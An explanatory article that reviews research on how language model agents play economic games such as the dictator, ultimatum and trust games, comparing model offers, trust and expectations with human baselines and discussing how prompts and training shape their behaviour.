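# Fairness and Cooperation Among Language Model Agents in Economic Games

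## What are these games, and what do they measure?

Economic games are small, formal decision problems in which the players' choices determine how much money each of them earns. Economists and psychologists have used them for decades to study fairness, trust and cooperation. The rules are simple enough that an experimenter can work out what a player who cared only about money would do and compare it with what people actually do. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, play these games. A language model that makes a player's decisions in a game is called an *agent*. Some researchers want to know whether agents could replace human subjects, who are slow and expensive to recruit. Others expect people to hand more of their buying and bargaining to agents, and want to know how those agents will treat the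 other party.

All of the games compare players' behavior with that of a self-interested player. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), a guide for social scientists, uses "self-interested" for people who do not care about the outcomes of others. It uses *social preferences* for the ways people rank different divisions of money between themselves and others. These preferences are not always kind, since many people will pay to raise another player's earnings in one situation and pay to lower them in another.

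### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In the dictator game, one player starts with an endowment of money or points and chooses how much of it to give to a second player, who has no move. A self-interested dictator would keep everything, but most people give something. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that dictators gave about 28% of the endowment on average.

Economists usually interpret the gift as altruism, since the recipient cannot respond and the dictator has nothing to gain. Bartoš and Levely (2023) point out in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* that a dislike of inequality or obedience to a norm would produce the same gift. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) set out the norm account in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*. On this account, people believe an equal split is proper,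 and giving less causes psychological discomfort that grows with the square of the shortfall. Dictators are less drawn to an equal split when they had to work for the money, because they may then see the recipient as less deserving. This is hard to explain if dictators simply like helping others.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests a split, which takes effect if a responder accepts it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive offer, so a self-interested proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders are much more likely to reject low offers. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc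 (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, note that people often reject offers below 20%.

Rejections are easier to interpret than offers. A responder who turns down 2 out of 10 loses 2 and costs the proposer 8. A wish to enlarge the total cannot explain this, because the total falls to zero. Giving up the 2 closes a gap of 6 between the players, and economists call the willingness to make that trade *inequality aversion*. A well-known model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt expresses it as a formula that gives more weight to being behind than to being ahead. The rejection can also be described as paying to punish the proposer, and a single rejection fits both descriptions.

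A generous offer is harder to interpret, since the proposer may care about fairness or may just fear rejection. Researchers therefore compare offers in the two games. People offer about 40% when the other player can refuse and give about 28% when the other player can't, which suggests that part of the ultimatum offer is meant to avoid rejection, although the two averages come from different pools of studies. Polachek and colleagues use the same comparison to test strategic reasoning in agents, since a player who wants only money should offer at least as much when the other player can refuse as when they can't. An agent that gives half in both games may understand the veto but have no reason to change its offer, so its equal offers don't show whether it can reason strategically.

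How people play the ultimatum game also depends partly on how much money is at stake. In a 2011 experiment in Northeast India, Andersen and colleagues had 916 people play it over sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth roughly 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sums grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to reject low offers. Polachek and colleagues later adapted the experiment for agents.

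### The trust game

Player A holds 10 and may send any part of it to player B. The experimenter triples whatever A sends, and B then decides how much to return. Suppose A sends 5. B receives 15 and returns 6. A ends with 10 − 5 + 6 = 11 and B with 15 − 6 = 9, a total of 20. If A had sent nothing, A would have had 10 and B nothing, so both gain from the exchange.

But a self-interested B returns nothing, and a self-interested A who expects this sends nothing. Economists therefore use the amount A sends as a measure of trust and the amount B returns as a measure of trustworthiness, a readiness to repay kindness at one's own expense.

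The main source of human baselines is *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Bartoš and Levely report that senders in these replications gave an average of 50% of their endowment, and receivers returned about 37% of what they received. If transfers are tripled, a sender who starts with 10 and behaves like the average would send 5 and get back about 5.5 from an average receiver, a gain of about 0.5.

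A more recent and more representative sample gives similar percentages. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the game with 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA. Senders sent 60% and receivers returned 34%. This return rate isn't directly comparable with one based only on the money B receives, because B also starts with 10 in this version and the 34% is a share of the total. If B receives 15, B has 25 to draw on, and 34% of that is 8.5, whereas 37% of 15 is about 5.6.

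Kovacs and colleagues also question whether the trust game measures only trust. They asked participants how much they expected to get back, measured their willingness to take risks and had them play a dictator game. The best single predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave as dictators, which accounted for 13% of the variation. Expected returns mattered too, but less. Some of what looks like trust in the game is therefore generosity.

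A variant of the dictator game helps separate the expectation of return from other motives for sending money. A sends B part of an endowment of 10, the experimenter triples it, and B can't return any of it. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), an early study of agents, compared this variant with the ordinary trust game. Whatever A sends when B can't reciprocate must come from generosity or a preference for larger totals. Only the extra amount A sends in the trust game points to an expectation of return. In *Economic games*, a guide for researchers, Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) recommend this approach more generally, choosing games and variants that differ in one feature and inferring the motive from the difference in behavior.

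### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

A *social dilemma* is a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case. Both players choose at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice first. These are the payoffs in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark that pits agents against one another, with the row player's payoff first:

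| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 instead of 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. A self-interested player therefore defects whatever the other does, and two such players end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each. In either case, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

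Cooperating in a single round shows that a player cares about something besides their own payoff, but not whether that is the other player, a larger total payoff, or a norm. Defection is also ambiguous, since a player may defect to get 3 or because they expect their partner to defect and don't want to be left with 0.

The public goods game extends the same problem to a group. In the version that Kovacs and colleagues used, four players start with 10 units each and decide how much to contribute to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of what each contributed. Each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it, so a self-interested player contributes nothing. Players end with 16 each if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 each if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth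 contributes nothing, the three end with 12 each and the fourth with 22.

People typically contribute something but well short of everything, and their contributions start high and fall over repeated rounds. The usual explanation is that many participants are conditional cooperators, who give more when they believe the rest of the group will give more, as Chaudhuri (2011) reports in a survey of public goods experiments. Bartoš and Levely add that many of these cooperators aim to pay in slightly less than the group average. A group of such people lowers its own average round after round, even without a committed free rider among them. Because a single contribution cannot reveal this pattern, the experimenter has to run several rounds or ask each player, as Kovacs and colleagues did, how much they would pay if the others paid 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.

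### Equity, efficiency and reciprocity

Two measures describe how a game turned out for the players as a group. *Equity* is how evenly the payoffs are spread among them, and *efficiency* is their total payoff as a fraction of the largest possible total. In the trust game round above, the players would have had the largest possible total, 30, if A had sent all 10. Their actual total of 20 is two thirds of that, and the split of 11 to 9 is close to even. A's transfer determines efficiency because it creates money, while B's return affects only equity because it moves money from one player to the other.

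The other games differ in how well they measure efficiency and equality. A dictator with 10 to divide can't change the total, so the plain dictator game doesn't measure efficiency. A rejected ultimatum offer leaves both players with nothing, which is perfectly equal but makes the total zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors earn equal payoffs, as two cooperators do, but only half the total. A lone defector and the partner share a total of 3 very unevenly.

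*Reciprocity* means treating players according to how they have behaved. In *direct reciprocity*, players respond to how they themselves were treated, as when B returns 6 because A sent 5, or a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma defects against someone who defected in the previous round. In *indirect reciprocity*, players respond to how someone treated others, as when a third player, C, sends B money because C has learned that B paid A back. Direct reciprocity requires that the same players meet again or move in turn, while indirect reciprocity can work between strangers if some record of past behaviour reaches them. Supplying such a record is one example of an *institution*, a rule added to a game that changes whom agents meet, what they know or what payments follow their actions.

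### How researchers run the games with agents

An experiment on an agent consists mostly of text. The researcher may begin with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the task. These can set a goal, such as earning as many points as possible, or assign a *persona*, a character for the model to adopt. The researcher then explains the rules of the game in ordinary prose and asks for a decision, often as a number. A program reads the number and calculates the payoffs. If the game has further rounds, the next prompt includes a record of the earlier ones.

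Language models choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called *temperature*. One answer may not be typical of a model, so researchers ask the same question many times. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models, from the old GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, at each model's default temperature. They combined two games, two levels of starting wealth and five stake sizes, and asked each model 150 times in each of the 20 combinations, for 3,000 answers per model. Those 3,000 answers are closer to a detailed picture of one player's habits than to a large sample of players, since they all come from a single trained model. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) instead varied the persona and set the temperature close to zero, so that a model would give nearly the same answer each time it played a given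 persona.

Researchers do not pay the agents in these games. Kovacs and colleagues paid their human participants for one task drawn at random, whereas Polachek and colleagues only told their agents that up to 200,000 rupees were at stake. Other studies use points instead of currency. In the trust game of *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), the sender holds 12 points and can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. An agent has no use for money or points, so whether it acts as if it wants them depends on its training and instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own total points. An agent that defects under that instruction is following it, so its defection is weak evidence of how it would act with no stated goal. Smaller changes in wording also matter. When Polachek and colleagues added one sentence asking the models to respond as a human would,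 seven of the ten raised their ultimatum offers.

The experiments also differ in who, if anyone, the model plays against. In the simplest setup, the partner is imaginary. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, for example, models made ultimatum offers that no responder received. This setup is cheap to run and isolates the opening move, but it cannot show how an agent reacts to good or bad treatment.

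Pairing an agent with a scripted partner shows how the agent reacts to its partner's behaviour. In their multi-round trust games, Mannekote and colleagues had Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models play the sender against receivers whose returns followed fixed rules. Every agent faces the same rules, so differences in what the agents send must come from the agents. The drawback is that a scripted partner follows its rule whatever the agent does, so it cannot come to trust the agent more or less.

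When models play each other, both sides can adapt, and the researcher can observe the equity and efficiency that a group of agents produces by itself. Tewolde and colleagues ran six models in every match-up, three times each, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Because three repetitions reveal little about any one pairing, they base their conclusions on the pooled results. An agent's score also depends on who it plays with, so a trusting agent can behave the same way throughout and still do well among cooperators and badly among defectors.

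Comparisons with the human baselines also need some care. The standard human averages come mostly from people who believed they were playing with people, and people in the experiments pooled in *Trust games* sent less when their counterpart was simulated. An agent may likewise send a different amount depending on whether its prompt describes the other player as a person, as another program or not at all.

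## How much do agents give when the other player has no say?

Researchers began giving language models the dictator game soon after ChatGPT came out. Brookins and DeBacker (2023), in *Playing games with GPT*, found that GPT-3.5 tended towards fair splits, much as people do. Ma (2024), in *Can machines think like humans?*, gave models demographic details and personality traits and found that these human identities did not make them give as humans do. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, objected that many such studies overlook the system prompt and small differences in wording. They used no personas and varied the system prompt, the wording, the sum of money and its unit.

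### Giving under neutral instructions

Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the task. In a typical version, the model was told that it had $10 and asked to decide how to distribute the money between itself and a participant. Each model answered each version ten times, for up to 100 answers per condition. The models could explain their answers at length. Each model then converted its own answers into numbers, and no second judge checked the conversion. The eight models were Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Most of these were small or already old when the study appeared in November 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of that time.

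Most of the models usually gave half, whereas people gave about 28% on average. When the models didn't split the money evenly, they tended to give more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it, and only Qwen showed a noticeable tendency to keep it.

The experiment also compared eight system prompts. One was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were the longer instructions behind the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots. The short ones made little difference to most models. DeepSeek's long prompt led several models to give more, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, and Grok's had the same effect on those two. But Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any of them, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Einwiller and colleagues did not test which sentences in the long prompts mattered. Companies that build products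 on these models write their own system prompts, so the same model may be more generous in one product than in another.

Some of the variation is hard to connect with any idea of fairness. People tend to give a smaller share of larger sums, but Gemini gave a larger share. It also gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Most models still usually chose an even split across all the amounts and units, which included litres of water and kilograms of rice.

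Shenkman, Parshakov and Matkin (2026) also found generous agents when they tested ten models from the USA, China and Russia in *Comparative analysis of large language models and human behavior in the Dictator Game*. The Russian news site Rambler reports that the models gave 41 to 68% more than human players. This is a relative increase, so if people give the 28 to 30% of the money that Rambler cites as typical, the models gave about 40 to 50%.

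In another version of the game, the dictator could take money from the other player. In the ordinary game, the meanest choice is to give nothing, so a player who wants to seem decent has to give something. When taking is possible, a player can seem decent just by leaving the other player's money alone. The models took money 29% less often than people did, and took less when they did so. Their restraint therefore wasn't limited to a game in which giving was the only way to show it.

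Results for individual models differ between the two studies. Qwen was the most self-interested model in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment but one of the two most generous in the Russian one. Einwiller and colleagues used a small version of Qwen, and differences in version or prompt could explain the reversal. Either way, knowing who developed a model does not reliably predict how much it will give.

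### Giving when the instructions recommend keeping the money

Polachek and colleagues found much less agreement among their ten models. The table shows the average share each model gave as dictator and offered as proposer, across the four stake sizes (20 to 20,000 rupees) for which human ultimatum offers exist.

| Player | Given as dictator | Offered in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
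| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| People in Northeast India | no data | 19% |

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. As dictator, it gave nothing in almost all of its 1,500 answers. Claude Opus 4.1 gave 4%, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave nearly half. Two models' identities are slightly uncertain because the paper's list of software versions has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 where the rest of the paper has GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

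The instructions Polachek and colleagues used may explain part of the difference between their results and those of Einwiller and colleagues. Polachek and colleagues took the instructions from the experiment in Northeast India, whose designers worded them to produce low offers so they could study how people respond. The proposer reads that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that the proposer will therefore earn the most by offering the minimum. Polachek and colleagues kept this advice and adapted it for the dictator game, so an agent that gives nothing may be selfish or may be following the advice.

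The human results suggest that the wording matters. The villagers offered 19% on average, less than half of the usual 40%, though they were also playing for unusually large sums. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in the ultimatum game is more direct evidence. In one published example, the model writes that proposers in real experiments often offer 30 to 50%, but that "the instructions here are pushing towards the rational choice". It also raises the possibility that the experiment is testing whether participants follow the advice. After reconsidering many times, it offers 5 rupees out of 20.

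Repeating one sentence in the prompt also had a large effect. All the prompts began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. In the version that raised most models' ultimatum offers, Polachek and colleagues repeated this request just before the model answered. In their regression, the repetition raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 21, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 7. A model's average under one prompt is therefore an unreliable estimate of any stable preference.

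Still, the advice can't explain everything, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o read it and gave nearly half anyway. The two studies also share no models, and Polachek and colleagues asked for a single number while Einwiller and colleagues let the models write freely. Separating these influences would require running the same models under both sets of instructions.

The comparison with people also depends on the human baseline. The paper's text is inconsistent about which models offered more than humans in the ultimatum game, but in its tables, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo offered more than the villagers' 19%. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 were close to that figure, and Kimi K1.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were well below it. Compared with the usual human average of 40%, only GPT-5.1 looks generous.

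### Do agents take account of the veto?

Five of the ten models consistently offered more when the other player could reject the offer: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The one exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo at the highest stake. Polachek and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of strategic reasoning and conclude that the other five models fail to distinguish between the games.

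That conclusion seems too strong. GPT-4 gave 49% as dictator but offered only 23% in the ultimatum game, so it did distinguish between the two games, though in the opposite direction from what was expected. The prompts also differ in more than the veto. The ultimatum prompt has five sentences arguing that a responder who cares about money will accept anything and that the proposer should offer the minimum, while the dictator prompt recommends the minimum in two. A model that acted on the longer argument would lower its offer even if it interpreted the veto correctly.

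The size of the stake had no consistent effect on the models. The villagers' average offer fell from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000, but among the models only Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced its ultimatum offers at every step, starting from 6%. As dictator, GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half at three of the five stakes and exactly a fifth at 2,000 rupees, in all 300 answers at each of those stakes, a pattern that no obvious principle of fairness explains.

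In half of the trials, Polachek and colleagues also told the models that they already had 493 rupees. Nearly all the models made lower ultimatum offers in those trials, with GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 offering roughly 15 percentage points less. Prior earnings had no significant effect on the villagers.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, ran the ultimatum game without advising models to offer the minimum. Their prompts explained the rules in a sentence or two and asked for a proposal and a reason. They used stakes from $10 to $10,000, described the other player as a person or another AI model, and had the model play for itself or advise a user. Each model answered 50 times per combination. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share the model would accept as responder, or advise a user to accept.

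| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the offers into three modes. In the payoff-maximising mode, the model makes and accepts very low offers, as GPT-5 mini usually did. In the human-like mode, it makes fairly even offers and turns down low ones. In the altruistic mode, it offers well over half. The same model can move between modes when the prompt changes. For example, Llama 3.3 70B offered an estimated 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but about 20% when it advised a user.

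On average, every model offered more than the smallest share it would accept itself. A proposer that expected the responder to have the same minimum could usually have kept more. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that when Llama 3.3 played for itself against another AI, it gave up 96% of the payoff it could have had.

Stakes had a clearer effect here than in Polachek and colleagues' experiment. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, and Llama 3.2 3B's offers fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change with the stakes, and Gemma's rose. The responder's identity also mattered. The DeepSeek model offered about 27 points more to a person than to another AI, while Gemma offered about 24 points less. All six models were small or medium-sized, and the two smallest offered the most.

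### Why do agents give so much?

Many of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's study justified generous offers by the risk of rejection. In one answer, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI responder to avoid ending up with nothing. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the altruistic offers actually reflect this risk. They were more careful in the earlier version, where they warned that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of how it chose its offer. Some of the reasons were also plainly wrong, such as the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

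Fear of rejection can explain at most part of this generosity. An even split would already be safe against almost any responder, so the fear doesn't justify offering 90%. In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the offer, yet Grok, Gemini and Llama still often gave away most of the money.

Another explanation is that models learn from human writing. People usually give much less than half as dictators, but they may write more about what is fair than about what they keep when nobody can object. A model trained on their writing could therefore learn to give more than people do. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol provide some support in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict…* (2025). They had chatbots predict what people did in dictator games, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o consistently overestimated people's altruism. But a model that overestimates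 other people's generosity may not be generous itself. The bias could also have come from training that the models received after they had learned from text.

That later training is the third possible cause. Developers have people compare a model's answers and then train the model towards the ones people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that this may make models too accommodating to bargain well, but they didn't test the idea by comparing the same model before and after the training. In a weak test of a related idea, Einwiller and colleagues found that a short system prompt telling a model it was a helpful assistant changed little compared with an empty prompt. Any effect of helpfulness must therefore already be present in the model.

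Helpfulness can explain almost any split unless one specifies who is being helped. Helping the other player means giving money away, but helping the experimenter may mean following the advice in the instructions and keeping everything. In Polachek and colleagues' dictator game, models trained as assistants gave anything from nothing to nearly half, so the training does not produce one level of generosity.

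Finally, agents have no use for money, so they lose nothing by giving it away. In Rambler's account of the Russian study, Parshakov similarly argues that models have no preferences or motives of their own, and that it is more accurate to speak of behaviour that looks altruistic within the task. Having no use for money might make generosity easy, but it doesn't explain why an agent would choose it, since the agent could just as well keep everything, as DeepSeek-R1 did. An even split might be a safe default, one possibility that Einwiller and colleagues raise. It could also reflect inequality aversion, which is easier to detect in games where making payoffs equal costs money.

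Araujo and Uhlig's comparison of playing and advising is the most useful evidence on these last two explanations, because a user can spend the winnings and an agent can't. If agents are generous because they have no use for money or because they want to help whoever they are talking to, they should give away less of a user's money than of their own. Four of the six models did. The drop was very large for Llama 3.3 70B, about 13 percentage points for DeepSeek, 10 for GPT-5 mini and 5 for Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma and Mistral showed no clear difference. The result fits both explanations but doesn't distinguish between them. It also comes from the ultimatum game, where the risk of rejection can affect offers too.

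### Splitting money on someone's behalf

People who let an agent decide how much to give may care less about its motives than about whether others will accept the result. Niszczota and Antoniou asked a representative sample of 1,153 people in the UK to rate how socially appropriate it would be for a dictator to give each whole-pound amount from £0 to £10. For half of them the dictator was a person, and for the other half it was a language model to which a person had delegated the choice. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report what they thought others would consider appropriate.

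Participants in both groups rated an even split the most appropriate choice, but they rated most of the model's splits lower than the same splits by a person. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's even split scored about 0.2 lower. The gap was similar when the model gave £4, with no reliable difference when it gave £8 or more. An agent that divides money equally therefore follows the norm people apply to each other, but gets less credit for it than a person would.

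In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the USA judged when it is appropriate to reject an ultimatum offer. They found it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was clear only for offers that gave the responder 6 or more out of 10. Anger at stingy models can't explain this difference, because these offers gave the responder more than half. When the model was the responder, participants judged its rejections about as appropriate as a human's, so they did not seem to object to a model enforcing fairness on someone's behalf. Participants in both experiments were judging games they weren't playing. They might have rated the generous splits differently if an agent had just given away their own money.

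## Do agents trust other players, and do they repay trust?

Sending money in a trust game and returning it are separate decisions, and a model may readily do one but rarely do the other. Researchers have studied senders much more than receivers.

### Do agents send money because they expect it back?

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues claimed that GPT-4 trusts much as people do. They had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5 and the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna then played the sender as each persona. Most of the models usually sent something, and most of GPT-4's personas sent more than the human average of about $6 out of $10.

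Xie and colleagues then compared the ordinary game with the dictator variant, in which the receiver can't return anything.

| Sender | Receiver can return money | Receiver can't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 |

Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4, like people, sends more money when the other player can send some back, but the effect is only a quarter as large as in people. GPT-4 sent about nine tenths as much when it could get nothing back, so most of its apparent trust was generosity or a preference for larger total payoffs.

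In a second test, GPT-4's personas chose between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better outcome. When the outcome depended on another player, 72% took the risk, but only 21% did when it depended on luck. The human figures were 54% and 29%, so GPT-4 exaggerated a human preference for relying on people over luck.

Xie and colleagues also had the models write out their beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding, and treated sensible reasons as evidence that the amounts weren't random. Such reasons are weak evidence, and *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) raises the same objection, but the comparison of amounts doesn't depend on them.

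Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, separated trust from generosity by varying whether the other player decided how much money to return. They first trained some copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents saying that chatbot users mostly want to help others, and other copies on documents saying that users mostly want to exploit others. Each copy then had $10 to send and saw a record of ten past exchanges, in which the other player had returned either a lot or very little. In some trials, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other player kept the rest.

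| Past returns | Who decides the return | Sent by copies that read about helpful users | Sent by copies that read about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Person | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Generous | Random device | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Very low | Person | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Very low | Random device | $5.4 | $7.2 |

In the last two rows, the copies that had read about exploitation sent almost nothing when a person was in charge but most of their money when a device was. Generosity can't explain the difference, because the other player kept the unreturned money either way. The copies may have distrusted the person, or they may have refused to reward someone who had exploited others. Sending $7.2 with the device in charge was also a poor way to make money, since the device's record was just as bad as the person's.

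A second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, showed a smaller gap in the same direction after the same training, sending $1.5 to the person and $3.5 to the device. When given no record, both kinds of OLMo copy predicted that sending a stranger $10 would return about $13. They still sent only $3.4 and $1.1, so a model's choice does not always match its forecast.

### How much do the model and its instructions matter?

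*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison of senders that includes models released in 2026. Its 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played a standard trust game, a repeated trust game and a gift-exchange game. The prompts gave the rules, the number of rounds and the history, but no goal. Trust index scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. For comparison, people send about half of their endowment.

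A model's developer explained more of the variation in trust than its size or reasoning ability did. The strongest models played only against scripted partners and only once in each condition, so their individual scores are imprecise. Still, the difference between nearly zero and two thirds is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) found in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* that an explicit goal can change a sender's behaviour completely. Their agents played ten rounds as sender against a program that always returned 0, 50 or 100% of the tripled money. Before each round, they learned how many rounds remained and how much the receiver had returned on average. Li and colleagues told the agents to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk. The table shows earnings as a share of the most a sender could have made against that receiver.

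| Model and instruction | Receiver returns 0% | Returns 50% | Returns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, helpful | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| o3-mini, maximise profit | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| o3-mini, seek risk | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, helpful | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seek risk | 57% | 99% | 98% |

The instruction to maximise profit made o3-mini earn less whenever the receiver was trustworthy. A sender who keeps all $10 in every round ends with $100, which is 67% of the $150 maximum it could earn by always sending everything to a receiver who returns half. OpenAI's o1-mini behaved similarly. In its written reasoning, it treated each round as a one-shot game in which the receiver would keep everything. An agent that acts on this belief never sends any money, so it can't find out that the receiver would have returned some.

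DeepSeek-R1's reasoning started from the same argument but included the option of sending a small amount first to test the receiver. The model then adjusted how much it sent based on what the receiver returned, so it lost little with a bad receiver and earned well with a good one. When instructed to seek risk, o3-mini kept sending everything to a receiver that returned nothing.

Rewording a game can change how a model plays it, even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many versions of seven economic tasks, including the trust game, varying only the framing and style. They fitted a simple statistical rule to a model's choices under some wordings and used it to predict the model's choices under another. The predictions were often clearly worse than those of a rule fitted to the new wording itself.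 DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the other four models, which were smaller or older, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1. A trust score from a single prompt, like those in Affonso's comparison, may therefore not hold when the same game is described differently.

### What do agents expect a stranger to return?

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to measure a model's expectations apart from its generosity and its attitude to risk. They were looking for its *prior*, the beliefs it holds before it sees any evidence, about the share of the money that a receiver will return. A prior is a range of more and less likely values, so one direct question can't reveal it. The procedure instead resembles a game of telephone:

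1. The researchers choose a starting share, such as 60%.
2. A program simulates five exchanges in which senders send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. After tripling, the receivers hold $75 in total. The program returns each dollar with a probability of 60%, or about $45 altogether.
3. The model reads the five exchanges and predicts what share a receiver will return in a new one.
4. The program uses that prediction as the new share and simulates five fresh exchanges. The model sees only these, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

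The influence of the starting share fades because each prediction falls between the share returned in the five exchanges and the share the model already expected. Suppose its prior expectations match the human data, in which receivers return 37% on average with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In the statistical model that Yan and colleagues use, these expectations carry as much weight as having seen receivers get $17 and return $6.30. If the exchanges then show $45 returned out of $75, the estimate is (6.3 + 45) / (17 + 75), or 56%. When 56% becomes the new starting share, the estimate falls to about 52%, and later estimates continue down towards 37%. A chain that starts at 10% climbs towards the same value. Because the simulated returns vary by chance, the predictions spread over a range instead of settling on a single number.

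Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains for each of 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, and the answers typically settled within 20 rounds. The method recovers the full prior only if each prediction is a random draw from the model's updated beliefs. If a model always gave its best estimate, its answers would settle around the right average but vary too little. Yan and colleagues also prompted each model to imagine being a behavioural economist studying the game, so the answers are forecasts of what people do in experiments, and the published averages may have been in a model's training data.

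Yan and colleagues compared these priors with the human data using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. GPT-4.1 came closest, at 0.130. GPT-5.2, a later model from the same developer, predicted lower returns than people actually make, as did Grok 4.1 Fast. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B produced two separate clusters of predictions, as if switching between two kinds of receiver.

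The researchers then tested whether the prior predicts a model's own choices, and they report the result for GPT-4.1. The model read about one past exchange and then played the receiver. The researchers predicted how much it would return by combining that exchange with each of three priors.

| Prior | Typical error | Correlation with GPT-4.1's returns |
|---|---|---|
| Every share equally likely | 0.161 | 0.79 |
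| Human data | 0.127 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1's own prior | 0.119 | 0.82 |

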